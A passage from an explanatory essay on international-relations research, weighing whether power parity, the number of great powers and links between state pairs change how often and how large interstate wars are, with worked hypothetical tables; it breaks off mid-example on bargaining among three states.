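Evenly matched states seem to get into conflict slightly more often than unequal ones, but the balance of power may not be the reason. Conflict researchers call near-equal power within a pair "parity" and a large advantage for one side "preponderance". The simplest counting argument leaves out the relative power of the two states.

### Deterrence or temptation?

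In balance-of-power theory, a state with a large advantage can impose its will on the rest because no world government exists to protect them. Two equal states deter each other because neither can count on winning.

Power-transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed in 1958, predicts that war is more likely when states are evenly matched. A dominant state shapes the international order to suit itself, and weaker states put up with this because they would lose a war. Once a dissatisfied state catches up, it has a real chance of winning, so the risk of war rises.

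In both theories, equality makes the outcome of a war uncertain. They differ over whether that uncertainty inhibits war or makes it likely, which *Measuring the ‘balances of power’* calls a central question in the field. They also lead to opposite advice, as Williams points out in *The Balance of Power and War*. Balance-of-power theory implies that governments should match their rivals' strength, while power-transition theory implies that a dominant state should keep its lead and offer concessions to rising powers.

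### Uncertainty and shifts in power

In models of bargaining, the balance of power does not by itself make war more or less likely. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, a war would cost each of them 5, and both know that the challenger has a 50% chance of winning. Fighting is worth 45 to each side, so both would prefer any split that gives the challenger between 45 and 55 to war. If the challenger had a 90% chance of winning, both would prefer any split that gave it between 85 and 95, so the range of possible deals would be just as wide.

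Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, argues that war results from the challenger's uncertainty, which is greatest when the two sides are nearly equal. For example, suppose a state's chance of winning is its share of the pair's combined strength. A challenger with a strength of 100 thinks its opponent's strength is equally likely to be 67 or 150, so its chance of winning is either 60% or 40%. If the challenger had a strength of 900 and the same doubt about its opponent, its chance would be either 93% or 86%.

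Now suppose the challenger can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, with the same territory and costs as before.

| Challenger's strength | Largest demand that either opponent would accept | Largest demand that only the weaker opponent would accept | Average result of the larger demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 65 | 50 |
| 900 | 91 | 98 | 89 |

The evenly matched challenger does better on average by demanding 65, which leads to war half the time. The much stronger challenger does better by settling for 91, which avoids war.

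Reed reports that the evidence on militarized conflict fits this account. But nobody records what governments privately believed before a dispute, so a test like this has to infer how uncertain they were.

The result also depends on what the challenger is uncertain about. Fey and Ramsay (2011) note that the political scientist James Fearon used the same bargaining model with uncertainty about the costs of war instead of the chance of victory. Equality then has no special importance, because it can be just as hard to tell how much a weak opponent is willing to suffer. Crisher (2014), in *Inequality Amid Equality*, applies this to evenly matched pairs and argues that those with more uncertainty about costs are more likely to fight. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa add that states partly choose how uncertain they are, since they can spend resources to learn more about their own capabilities and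 readiness.

War can also break out without uncertainty if power is about to shift. Suppose a state has a 60% chance of winning today but will have only a 30% chance next year. With the same territory and costs, fighting now is worth 55 to it, while next year its opponent would give up at most 35 to avoid a war. The opponent could promise 55 today, but would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that problems of this kind can explain wars that uncertainty cannot.

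A fall from 90% to 60% would create the same problem, so the two sides do not have to be nearly equal. The attacker is also the declining state, whereas power-transition theory expects it to be the rising one. In *Commitment Problems*, Williams cautions that even a large and seemingly inevitable shift is not enough on its own to cause a war.

### What the tests find

Lemke and Werner (1996), in *Power parity, commitment to change, and war*, tested whether parity makes war more likely when a challenger also wants to change the existing order. They studied local hierarchies as well as a global one, so that minor powers could count as rivals for leadership of their own region. They treated a challenger as committed to change if its military build-up was extraordinary and exceeded the dominant state's. War was significantly more likely when the contenders reached parity and the challenger's build-up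 was larger. This held for major powers and for the subset of minor powers they examined.

The build-up is an awkward measure of motive, because a state that expects a war will arm for it whatever the war's cause. Pairs of states contending for leadership are also few and unusual, so the result may not apply to other pairs.

Williams's chapter on the balance of power uses all pairs of states from 1816 to 2014 and allows for contiguity, distance, major powers and years of peace. Its results support different theories depending on how Williams sets up the data. Stronger states start more confrontations when the analysis predicts which state will start one, in line with balance-of-power theory. But when it predicts only which pairs will have a confrontation, equal pairs have more, in line with power-transition theory. Williams says he does not know why the results differ.

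The two results are compatible. Suppose each state in an equal pair has a 0.5% chance of starting a confrontation in a given year, while in an unequal pair the chance is 0.55% for the stronger state and 0.25% for the weaker one. The equal pair is then more likely to have a confrontation (about 1% a year against 0.8%), even though the stronger state in the unequal pair is more likely to start one than any of the other three states.

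Neither version fully tests power-transition theory, because both use the balance of power at one moment and leave out whether it is changing.

Both effects are also small. Williams's estimate for the logarithm of the power ratio is 0.084, which means that a state ten times as strong as its opponent has about 21% higher odds of starting a confrontation than a state equal to its opponent. Being neighbours multiplies the odds by about 23. In Bremer's study, the power gap also ranked well below geographic closeness.

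### Does equality only look dangerous?

Gibler argues that equality and conflict go together because both result from how states enter the international system. Neighbours often enter together and develop under similar conditions, so they tend to have similar capabilities. Their capabilities then change little relative to those of other states, so the pair stays about equal. If neighbours also inherit unsettled borders, they will fight more often than other pairs, but not because they are equal.

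A hypothetical example shows how large the resulting illusion could be. Suppose 100 pairs of neighbours entered the system together and each has a 5% chance of a dispute every year, while 900 other pairs each have a 0.1% chance. Suppose also that 80 of the neighbouring pairs are evenly matched, but only 180 of the others are.

| | Number of pairs | Expected disputes a year | Average chance per pair |
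|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pairs | 260 | 4.18 | 1.6% |
| Unequal pairs | 740 | 1.72 | 0.2% |

Equal pairs appear to be about seven times as dangerous, even though equality has no effect in this example.

Gibler tested the argument on disputes from 1816 to 2001, using several indicators of the conditions under which states entered the system. Each indicator alone eliminated the statistical relationship between parity and the start of disputes. He also found no relationship between parity and war over the same period.

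This seriously challenges the claim that equality causes conflict, but does not disprove it. If the conditions of entry make neighbours equal, and equality then makes them fight, controlling for those conditions would hide a real effect of equality. The statistics alone cannot show whether this or Gibler's explanation is right.

His finding that capabilities rarely change also limits what the data can show about power-transition theory. The theory is about one state overtaking another, which happens in few pairs, so a test on all pairs could miss the effect. But among great powers already in dispute with each other between 1816 and 1989, rough equality seems to have made war more likely once researchers allow for geography, alliances and nuclear deterrence.

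Most wars are between unequal states or coalitions, a point Gibler credits to a colleague, Marc Hutchison. That alone doesn't count strongly against the parity theory, because there may simply be more unequal pairs. If nine in ten pairs were unequal and equal pairs were four times as likely to fight, about 70% of wars would still be between unequal states.

### A poor measure of power

All of these tests depend on measuring power well. The standard measure for a pair is the capability ratio, which compares the two states' scores on the Composite Index of National Capabilities. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that this ratio predicts the outcomes of militarized disputes barely better than random guessing.

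The Dispute Outcome Expectations score is based on the same data as the capability ratio. Machine learning is used to estimate from past disputes how the six components relate to the outcome, instead of averaging them with equal weight. The score is about ten times as good as the capability ratio at predicting outcomes.

Changing the measure can also change conclusions about the causes of conflict. Using their own score, Carroll and Kenkel repeated a 2008 study by Reed and others on the balance between a state's power and the benefits it already enjoys. Unlike the original study, they found that conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits had a preponderance of power. A strong state with few benefits has the most to gain from a new settlement, so the important factor here is the mismatch between power and benefits. When they substituted their score in 18 other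 studies that account for power, the statistical models usually fitted the data better.

The capability ratio is better at predicting who wins wars. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* finds that relative military capability has a stronger effect on victory than wealth or democracy, and that states with greater capabilities fight shorter wars. The outcomes of disputes are harder to predict from capabilities, since a dispute such as a fishing boat seizure or a border alert may end without either side's military strength mattering much.

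Governments may also avoid fights whose outcome is obvious. The disputes that do occur would then be the ones in which the ratio was a poor guide to the outcome, so the ratio could seem useless for predicting their outcomes and still affect which disputes occur. *War Is in the Error Term* similarly argues that if war happens because states are uncertain about each other, the factors everyone can observe beforehand will leave much of it unexplained.

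The choice of measure sometimes matters, as the reversal of the 2008 result shows, though Williams thinks it seldom matters much, because the available measures are strongly correlated. A noisy measure also tends to hide real effects, so some of the weak results on parity, including Gibler's, may reflect poor measurement.

Whether two states are evenly matched can also depend on where they fight. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) reports that researchers still disagree about whether parity or preponderance is more likely to trigger disputes, and argues that they have neglected Boulding's loss-of-strength gradient. If strength falls by 1 for every 1,000 kilometres, as in the earlier example, states 6,000 kilometres apart with strengths of 10 and 4 at home would be equal on the weaker state's soil, but their capability ratio would be 10 to 4 wherever they fought.

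### Four actors, six pairs

Four actors always form six pairs, but the number of equal pairs depends on how power is divided. In the table below, if equality makes war more likely, each equal pair has a 3% yearly chance of war and each unequal pair 1%. If equality makes war less likely, these figures are reversed. If it has no effect, every pair has a 2% chance.

| Strengths | Equal pairs | Unequal pairs | Expected wars a year if equality is dangerous | If equality deters | If it has no effect |
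|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 6 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 3 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 53, 27, 13, 7 | 0 | 6 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

If one of four actors is dominant and the other three are equally weak, only three of the six pairs are unequal. All six are unequal only when no two actors are close in strength.

A fifth actor raises the number of pairs from six to ten, an increase of 67%. A newcomer with a strength of 10 forms three equal pairs and one unequal pair when it joins the group with one dominant actor. Expected wars then rise by 83% if equal pairs are more likely to fight than unequal ones, and by 50% if they are less likely to. A newcomer with a strength of 70 would form one equal pair and three unequal ones, which swaps the two percentages.

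The effect on the scaling exponent fades as the group grows. With one dominant actor and 186 equally weak ones, 17,205 of the 17,391 pairs are evenly matched, so the average chance of war per pair is almost the same as for an evenly matched pair. Once the shares of matched and unmatched pairs level off, the number of wars again grows with the number of pairs, provided that the risk for each kind of pair stays constant.

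These calculations use only the balance within each pair. Hegre found that powerful countries also tend to fight more, and including this would raise the risk in the dominant actor's pairs.

The threefold difference in risk is also probably far too large. If the more dangerous kind of pair had only a 20% higher chance of war, switching all six pairs from one kind to the other would change the expected number of wars by about a fifth. Adding a fifth actor would still raise that number by at least 55%, whatever its strength and however power was divided among the first four.

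## Does the number of great powers change how often wars occur?

Researchers have found no consistent link between the number of great powers and the number of wars. There is somewhat better evidence that wars are larger when there are more than two leading powers. Scholars call the number of leading powers, or of the blocs around them, the polarity of the international system. A system with two is bipolar, and one with more is multipolar.

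Great powers are a useful test of the counting argument because most of them can reach one another, so few of their pairs are as unlikely to fight as Bolivia and Nepal. But in *Bipolarity and War*, Wayman counts only four to eight great powers at any time from 1815 to 1965, which makes 6 to 28 pairs.

### Less attention for each rival

In the earlier calculation with four actors, adding a fifth raised the expected number of wars by at least 55%. The political scientist Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer, a founder of the Correlates of War Project, drew the opposite conclusion from the same growth in pairs in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964). They expected wars to become rarer and less intense as a system moved from two powers towards many.

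Part of their argument is that when there are only two powers, every quarrel has the same two sides. With more powers, an opponent on one issue can be an ally on another, which makes lasting hostility less likely. Wayman gives the example of Egypt and Saudi Arabia, which fought each other in Yemen in the 1960s but were both hostile to Israel.

Additional powers can also act as go-betweens. In a system of N powers, each pair has N − 2 outsiders, so there are none in a system of two and six for each pair in a system of eight. In 1968, France offered Paris as neutral ground for talks between the United States and North Vietnam, and both accepted. But governments can also exploit divided loyalties. The Soviet Union won friends in the Arab world, where its communism was unpopular, by arming militant governments against Israel.

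The other part of the argument concerns attention. If a government divides its attention equally among N − 1 other powers, each receives a share of

1/(N − 1)

Deutsch and Singer assumed that a government must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before it will move towards armed conflict, according to *Deutsch and Singer Multiple Power* (2008), a set of reading notes on their article. With more powers, each one gets a smaller share, and an arms race between any two of them is harder to sustain.

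Whether this reduces the total number of wars depends on how strongly attention affects the risk. The table compares three assumptions, with the expected number of wars between two powers set at 1. The 20% minimum in the last column is invented.

| Powers | Pairs | Attention per rival | Wars if risk is proportional to attention | Wars if risk is proportional to attention squared | Wars if risk is constant above a 20% minimum |
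|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.63 | 10 |
| 8 | 28 | 14% | 4 | 0.57 | 0 |

If a pair's risk of war is proportional to attention, the expected number of wars is N/2, which rises with the number of powers but more slowly than the number of pairs. The expected number falls only if risk drops faster than attention. This could happen if war requires both governments to be preoccupied with each other, because risk would then depend on the product of their two equal shares of attention, which is the square of one share.

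If war requires a strict minimum of 20% of a power's attention, wars increase in proportion to the number of pairs up to six powers, then stop at seven, when each share falls below the minimum. With a minimum of 10%, they would keep increasing up to eleven powers. Smaller shares of attention therefore do not guarantee fewer wars, and could accompany more over a realistic range of four to eight powers.

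A government is also unlikely to divide its attention equally among its rivals. It can concentrate on the one that worries it most, and alliances make that easier. If eight powers form two hostile alliances of four, each government again faces a single opposing bloc.

Deutsch and Singer expected a multipolar system to destroy itself eventually, but more slowly than a tight bipolar one. As historical evidence of how states disappear, they cited the Italian city-states, whose number fell from 70 or 80 to 10 between 1300 and 1527. They defined stability as the probability that no state becomes dominant, most states survive and no large-scale war breaks out. A system with frequent small wars could therefore still count as stable.

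### More rivals to misjudge

Kenneth Waltz, another political scientist, agreed that more powers divide a government's attention, but thought that this made war more likely. A government with several rivals has more chances to misjudge one of them. It also has to guess who will side with whom, and the number of possible line-ups grows much faster than the number of pairs. If every power takes part, two powers can form opposing sides in one way, three in 3 ways, five in 15 and eight in 127.

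Waltz had the Cold War in mind. The United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a nuclear attack and strike back, which deterred both. Each was also strong enough to restrain its own allies. When Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956, the United States could make them back down because it did not depend on them for its security.

Germany was in a weaker position in 1914. Its only European ally was Austria-Hungary, and it felt surrounded by enemies, so it backed Austria-Hungary's demands on Serbia unconditionally. Wayman uses this contrast to explain why wars may spread further when the leading powers need their allies.

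Wayman also argues that Waltz and his opponents were partly talking about different things. Waltz calls a system bipolar when two states have most of the power, whereas Deutsch and Singer's objection applies to a system divided into two hostile camps. The Second World War, for example, had two camps but several great powers. A system could also have two dominant states and many cross-cutting friendships, and Wayman thinks this combination would be the most peaceful.

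### The main tests

The table compares five tests of these ideas. *International Subsystems* (Haas, 1970) compared regional groups of states over three centuries, and *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Motin, 2024) studied systems with exactly three great powers. Wayman ran his own test and also discusses Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's work. Singer followed up his theory in a 1972 study with Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey.

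| Test | Period | Measure of polarity | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haas | 1649–1963 | Number of poles in each regional system | Number and length of wars | Fewer but longer wars with two poles |
| Singer, Bremer and Stuckey | 1820–1965 | How unequally the major powers share their total capabilities | Nation-months of war | Inequality went with more war in the nineteenth century and less in the twentieth |
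| Bueno de Mesquita | Twentieth century | Pairs of alliance blocs among all states | Amount of war in the next five years | More war with more pairs |
| Wayman | 1815–1965 | Whether the top two powers hold over half of major-power capabilities | Number of wars and nation-months of war | Little difference in number, but larger wars when the top two hold less than half |
| Motin | Three ancient and medieval systems | Exactly three great powers | Wars that involve most great powers | More frequent than with two powers or with more than three |

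A nation-month is one state at war for one month. This measure combines the length of a war with the number of participants, so it is a poor measure of how often wars begin. One war in which ten states fight for 50 months produces 500 nation-months, as do 25 wars in which two states fight for 10 months each.

### Do more powers mean more wars?

Haas's results come closest to supporting the counting argument. His dataset, *International Subsystems, 1649-1963* (Haas 1992), covers 21 systems, including some from Asia and pre-colonial Hawaii as well as Europe. Systems with more poles had more wars in two of the war lists he used.

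They also had more member states, however, and the analysis grouped the number of poles and the number of members into a single factor. It therefore cannot show whether additional great powers led to more wars or whether additional states of any kind did. One version of the analysis used 68 variables to describe 21 systems, which could easily have produced patterns by chance. Wayman adds that Haas may have classified the systems impressionistically, without making clear whether "bipolar" referred to power or to alliances.

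Bueno de Mesquita sorted all states into blocs of allies and used the pair formula to calculate the number of pairs of blocs. In the twentieth century, the correlation between this number and the amount of war over the next five years was 0.32, so the number of pairs accounted for about 10% of the variation in war. An increase in the number of pairs was more strongly correlated with later war, at 0.52.

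Wayman objects that this treats all blocs as equally important. In 1960, one bloc consisted of Finland and Mongolia. Adding it to the ten others raised the number of pairs from 45 to 55, as much as adding NATO would have. Since the number of blocs also grew as new states became independent, the correlation could reflect anything else that changed over the century.

Charles Ostrom and John Aldrich partly avoided this problem by counting only blocs that contained a major power and major powers outside any bloc. According to Wayman, their results supported an earlier conclusion that the number of independent actors may not matter very much. Their study is the most direct test of the counting argument among great powers, though Wayman suspects that growth in the number of minor powers still affected the count.

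Wayman's own data suggest the same. The top two powers held less than half of major-power capabilities in 34% of years, and 27% of the wars involving major powers began in those years. Such wars were therefore about 28% less frequent when power was more widely spread than in other years, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The data show no sign of the increase that Waltz would expect.

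Wayman counted great powers' wars against smaller states as well as their wars with each other, so the result does not depend on wars between great powers alone. This matters because great powers form far more pairs with smaller states than with each other. In a world of 187 states, an increase from five great powers to eight would raise the number of pairs that include at least one great power from 920 to 1,460, or by 59%.

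### Is three the most dangerous number?

A system of three powers could be very peaceful or very violent. If the three are equally strong and one tries to conquer another, the third will help the victim, because it would otherwise face a rival twice its size. None of them therefore has much reason to attack alone. But if two join forces against the third, there is no other power to help it.

Motin expects violence among three great powers, partly because of the counting argument that three powers form three pairs, while two form only one. He tests this on the eastern Mediterranean kingdoms that succeeded Alexander the Great's empire (281–202 BC), the Three Kingdoms of China (214–264) and the three states that divided China from 535 to 577. He counts only "central wars", which are intense, involve most of the great powers and can threaten the survival of at least one of them.

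There were nine such wars in 174 years, or one every 19 years. For comparison, Motin gives one every 35 years in bipolar systems and one every 39 years in the multipolar system centred on Europe between 1556 and 1945. In a larger dataset, the rates are one every 31 years for bipolar systems and one every 85 years for multipolar ones.

These rates do not rise with the number of pairs. Going from two powers to three triples the number of pairs, but the rate of central war less than doubles. Five powers form ten pairs, but the rate for multipolar systems is about half the rate for three powers.

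The definition of a central war could explain some of this pattern, because it requires a majority of the great powers to take part. A war between two great powers can therefore qualify in a system of three but not in a system of five, where at least three must take part. This makes multipolar systems look more peaceful than they were.

The number of cases is also small. Nine of the 19 central wars occurred in tripolar periods, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 10% of the time if the true rate were the same in tripolar systems as in Europe's multipolar one. The count also depends on judgement. Motin leaves out the Chremonidean War between Egypt and Macedon because it threatened neither state's survival, and he acknowledges that the fighting among the Three Kingdoms could count as a single conflict. Counting the three central wars in that fighting as one would lower the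 tripolar rate to one central war every 25 years.

Finally, the states in all three systems were fighting over the remains of an empire. The Chinese states wanted to reunify China, and Alexander's successors wanted to rebuild his empire. The states in each system might have fought just as often if there had been four or five of them.

### More powers and larger wars

Polarity is more clearly related to the size of wars than to their number. In Wayman's data, three-quarters of the wars that began when power was widely spread were large, compared with a quarter of those that began when two states held most of it. The first group includes both world wars. The relationship weakens somewhat if he changes the cutoff between large and small wars or between the two kinds of system.

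This result contradicts the expectation that multipolar systems would have frequent small wars and bipolar systems rare large ones. Haas had found that wars in bipolar systems were longer. Both results could be right, since a long war between two states may still produce fewer nation-months of war than a short war among many.

Levy finds in *War in the Modern Great Power System* that wars between great powers have become less frequent over five centuries but more serious in every respect except duration. These wars occurred about once per decade on average, according to Levy's *War and Peace* (2017), but there were only three in the twentieth century and arguably none since 1945.

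The number of great powers cannot easily explain that decline, at least over the last two centuries. Wayman's list has five great powers in 1816 and five in 1965, although other states joined and left the list in between.

Wayman's results for alliances differ between centuries. In the twentieth century, there was less war after alliance blocs broke up, as Deutsch and Singer would expect (the correlation between changes in the two was −0.56). In the nineteenth century, more war followed when the powers were less tightly allied. Singer and Melvin Small had found a similar reversal with different measures of alliances. Wayman suggests that rising hostility in the nineteenth century may have caused war and also led governments to leave their blocs and keep their options open. He could not test this because he had no measure of hostility.

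### Why the findings conflict

Researchers disagree about what they are measuring. In Wayman's data, the share of power held by the top two states and the tightness of alliances are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. Even measures of the same thing can give conflicting results. The 1950s were the decade in which alliances came closest to forming two camps since the Napoleonic Wars by Wayman's measure, but one of the four most multipolar decades by Bueno de Mesquita's.

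The same problem affects descriptions of the present. Motin counts three great powers today (the United States, China and Russia), while others he cites count one or two. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, describes a world moving towards unbalanced multipolarity in *Assumption Testing* (2023). The Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on security policy, considers it unclear whether the system is truly multipolar yet. *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* notes that scholars hardly agree on what polarity means or how to measure it.

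The choice of which states count as great powers can change the number of wars recorded between them. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, which was a war between great powers only if China was one. The Correlates of War Project includes China among the great powers of the Cold War, but Motin excludes it because it lacked a nuclear force that could survive an attack.

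The choice of war list may matter less. *The Distribution of Wars over Time* (Mansfield 1988) found that the main lists correlate poorly with one another, but that many tests of the link between war and a dominant state gave much the same results whichever list was used.

The Cold War is the only clear case since 1816 of two states being far more powerful than the rest, and it began at almost the same time as the nuclear age. The superpowers did not fight a direct war with each other, which could be due to bipolarity, nuclear weapons or both. Deutsch and Singer noted that their argument left out radical changes in weapons.

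A long peace is also possible without either. From the end of the Franco-Prussian War in 1871 until 1914, the only war between great powers was the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and some scholars doubt that Japan was yet a great power. Wayman's figures show that power was spread unusually evenly around 1900, so by Waltz's reasoning this should have been a dangerous time.

Other explanations compete with polarity. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) describes the nineteenth century as extraordinarily peaceful and reports that war was less frequent when military technology and organisation favoured attackers. Cooperation among the great powers may also matter. Between 1816 and 2007, the world was more peaceful when power was concentrated and the major powers also cooperated through shared institutions and alliances not directed against one another. This cooperation was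 strongest just after the Napoleonic Wars and weakest between 1950 and 1970. Both periods had about five major powers, so simply counting them would not reveal this difference.

War can also change polarity. The Second World War removed Germany, Italy and Japan as great powers and left two states far stronger than the others. If countries are exhausted after a large war, the following years may be peaceful whatever the number of great powers. Wayman found that alliance blocs tended to loosen after wars, which makes it harder to tell cause from effect.

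All these problems are worse because polarity changes slowly. If the number of great powers stays the same for decades, a dataset with one row for each of 200 years contains only a few independent comparisons. Great-power wars are also so rare that, as with Clauset's large wars, even a doubling of the risk would be hard to distinguish from chance.

### How much could more great powers add?

A rise from four great powers to eight multiplies the number of pairs among them by 4.7. A 4.7-fold increase in great-power wars would be easier to detect than a doubling, and Ostrom and Aldrich's result suggests that it did not happen. The number of great powers could still have a moderate effect in either direction.

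Even if wars among the great powers rose in proportion to the number of pairs, the worldwide number of wars would change only modestly. Suppose five powers have one war among them per decade, the average over five centuries, and each pair's risk stays constant as the number of powers rises to eight. They would then have 2.8 wars per decade. The additional 0.18 wars a year would raise Clauset's worldwide rate of one interstate war every 1.91 years by about a third. At the twentieth century's rate of three great-power wars in a hundred years, the increase would be only about 10%.

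The effect on deaths could be much larger if one of the additional wars were a world war.

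## Can each pair be treated as a separate risk?

A war between two states can draw in their allies and neighbours, so one pair's risk of war depends on whether other pairs are at war. If each pair's total chance of being at war stays the same, this dependence makes wars rarer and larger but leaves the expected number of pairs at war unchanged. The dependence also makes many published findings about pairs less certain than they look.

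### One war, 155 pairs

The Second World War is the clearest example. Harrison and Wolf begin their count with 7 Axis countries against 18 Allies and victims of Axis aggression, or 126 opposing pairs. They add 17 pairs for France's change to the Axis side and 12 for the later changes by Italy, Bulgaria and Romania, for a total of 155. Many of these countries never fought each other, and some pairs became opponents only after others had made peace. Harrison and Wolf defend the count by arguing that allies could use their resources for each other.

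Independent pairs would almost never produce such a cluster. About 65 states existed in 1939, forming 2,080 pairs. At Jackson and Nei's average rate for 1820 to 1959, that many independent pairs would start about seven wars in six years.

The war also put many countries on the same side. The first 25 countries in the count form 300 pairs, of which 174 were allies or at least shared an enemy. In *A Critique of Dyadic Design*, Cranmer and Desmarais (2015) also find that, in international conflict generally, two states fighting the same third state are unlikely to fight each other. Dependence can therefore lower the risk for some pairs while raising it for others.

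### Ten actors and 45 pairs

Ten actors form 45 pairs. Suppose each pair has a 1% chance of being at war in a given year. The table compares three ways the pairs' risks could be related. In the middle row, the actors belong to two alliances of five. The 25 pairs with one actor in each alliance are either all at war or all at peace, and the 20 pairs inside the alliances are independent.

| Relation between pairs | Chance of at least one war | Expected wars a year | Average pairs per war | Expected warring pairs |
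|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 36% | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Two alliances of five | 19% | 0.21 | 2.1 | 0.45 |
| All fight together or not at all | 1% | 0.01 | 45 | 0.45 |

The last column is 45 times 1% in every row, so if each war includes more pairs, there must be fewer wars. The bottom row is an extreme case in which every state fights every other. A war with two sides could include at most 25 of the 45 pairs.

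If the risks of war for different pairs of states are linked, a dangerous world can look safe for a long time. The chance of 50 years without a war is 61% if all pairs fight together or not at all, but less than one in a billion if the pairs are independent.

Dependence between pairs also changes how the number of wars grows. With 20 actors there are 190 pairs, so the expected number of warring pairs rises from 0.45 to 1.9 whether or not the pairs are independent. The chance of at least one war rises from 36% to 85% if the pairs are independent, but stays at 1% if they all fight together. The number of warring pairs could therefore rise steeply while the number of wars stays flat.

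This is unlikely to explain why interstate wars did not multiply along with the number of states. For it to do so, wars would have had to involve many more states over time, but Gleditsch and Pickering found that the number of states taking part in wars declined over the twentieth century.

The example also depends on whether the 1% includes wars that a pair joins, as it does in the table, or only wars that it starts. If each pair has a 1% chance of starting a war, and each war then draws in one more pair on average, joining makes wars larger without making them rarer. The chance of at least one war is still 36%, but the expected number of warring pairs doubles to about 0.9.

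### How far does this undermine research on pairs?

Most statistical studies of war multiply together the probabilities for every pair of states in every year. This is valid only if the pairs are independent after the model accounts for factors such as democracy and relative power.

Cranmer and Desmarais use 1939 to show how unrealistic it is to treat each pair as a separate risk. Britain gave the invasion of Poland as its main reason for declaring war on Germany, but a standard model treats the German–Polish and British–German wars as unrelated. Dividing the two world wars into pairs turns them into more than 500 wars, over half the total for the twentieth century.

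Poast (2010), in *(Mis)Using Dyadic Data to Analyze Multilateral Events*, considers data on pairs completely unsuitable for studying major wars and large alliances. Splitting such an event into pairs discards the information about which states acted together, and Poast's simulations show that this substantially biases the results. He instead treats each group of states, whatever its size, as one observation. But the number of possible groups can be very large. Ten actors form 45 pairs but 1,013 groups of two or more, and 187 states form over a million groups of three. Poast therefore proposes sampling the groups, so that researchers can study large events without listing every one.

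Dependence between pairs can also make a factor appear to matter when it does not. Cranmer and Desmarais simulated 500 networks of sanctions among 25 states. States tended to sanction those that already faced sanctions from others. The simulation also included a measure of shared interests that had no effect on sanctions. An ordinary regression on pairs wrongly found an effect about 10 to 15 percentage points more often than a network model with the right form of dependence. But a network model with the wrong form did no better than the regression, so researchers need to know how pairs affect each other.

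The problem is larger in real data. In *Dyadic Analysis in International Relations* (2014), Erikson, Pinto and Rader examined whether democracies trade more with each other, using 2,346 pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. They shuffled the countries' democracy scores 1,000 times, so that any remaining link with trade was a coincidence. A standard test with a 10% error rate should have found a false effect in about 10% of the shuffled datasets, but it found one in 60% to 94% of them, depending on the model. Allowing for repeated observations of the same pair barely helped, and the error rate was still 52% to 93% in the four models they checked.

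Pairs can't be treated as separate risks, mainly because a change in one country affects all its pairs at once. In a world of 187 states, a single revolution changes the data for 186 pairs, and a standard test counts these as 186 separate pieces of evidence. The finding on trade still held after correcting for this, but it looked much less certain. In the preferred model, the probability of a result at least as strong arising by chance rose from 1 in 10²⁵ to 3.6%.

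Carlson, Incerti and Aronow (2021), in *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations*, applied a similar correction to 22 studies from the journal *International Organization*. On average, the corrected margin of error was 1.74 times the published one. About two-thirds of the statistically significant findings remained significant. The effect of the correction varied widely between studies of conflict. All 24 estimates in a study of revolutions and conflict remained significant, but the only estimate in a study of alliances and conflict did not.

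These figures probably understate the problem, as Carlson and colleagues acknowledge, because their correction links only pairs that share a state. The correction would treat Britain's alliance with France before the First World War as unrelated to Germany's with Austria-Hungary, though Cranmer and Desmarais think one formed to balance the other.

Diehl and Wright (2016) reply in *A conditional defense of the dyadic approach* that every choice of unit simplifies reality, and that pairs can be the best choice for a question about how two states interact. Most disputes have one state on each side, which gives their defence some support. Their defence is weakest for the few wars that spread widely, which also tend to be the deadliest.

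Even Cranmer and Desmarais suspect that many findings from research on pairs are correct. They also accept an ordinary regression if each pair's behaviour depends only on what other pairs did in earlier periods and the model includes that history. Yearly data often don't meet this condition. For example, Britain declared war on Germany two days after Germany invaded Poland, so both events appear in the same year.

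The average risk per pair is still usable in the counting argument, but estimates of the chance of at least one war are less reliable. Claims about why some pairs are more dangerous than others are also less reliable, especially when the statistical evidence for them was already borderline.

### How outsiders change a pair's risk

An alliance can deter an attack or turn a local war into a larger one. In *Ties that Bias in International Conflict*, Gartzke and Gleditsch (2021) point out that most studies consider only alliances within a pair, or outside intervention in the same dispute. States also form alliances to draw others into their quarrels. Gartzke and Gleditsch found that a pair's ties to third and fourth states affected whether conflict began, as did the pair's location relative to ongoing wars.

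A promise of support can embolden the state that receives it as well as deter its enemy. Trager (2015), in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, argues that a more powerful protector can therefore make war more likely. If a promise would only deter, the protector would have reason to make it even if it didn't intend to fight, so other states would learn nothing from it. The promise is informative only if it emboldens the protected state more than it deters the enemy, which makes it risky to give. If the protector is too strong, its promises may not meet this condition. Other states then can't infer its intentions from them and are more likely to misjudge what it will do.

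War on one front can also cause war on another. *Rationalist Explanations for Two-Front War* models a central state with an enemy on each side, where uncertainty about one enemy can lead to war with both. If the central state wins on one front, it will be stronger on the other. The second enemy may therefore join the war early, as in the Napoleonic Wars, or the central state may attack one enemy first to gain an advantage, as in the First World War.

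### Bargaining among three states

Two fully informed states can always find a deal that both prefer to war, if they can trust each other to keep it. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop 2017) shows that this is not always true of three states.

Suppose three equally strong states disagree about a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. State A wants 0, B wants 20 and C wants 100, and each loses one point for every unit between the policy and its preference. The winner of a war sets the policy. A loses another 5 points if it fights, B loses 20 and C loses 32. All three states know all of this.

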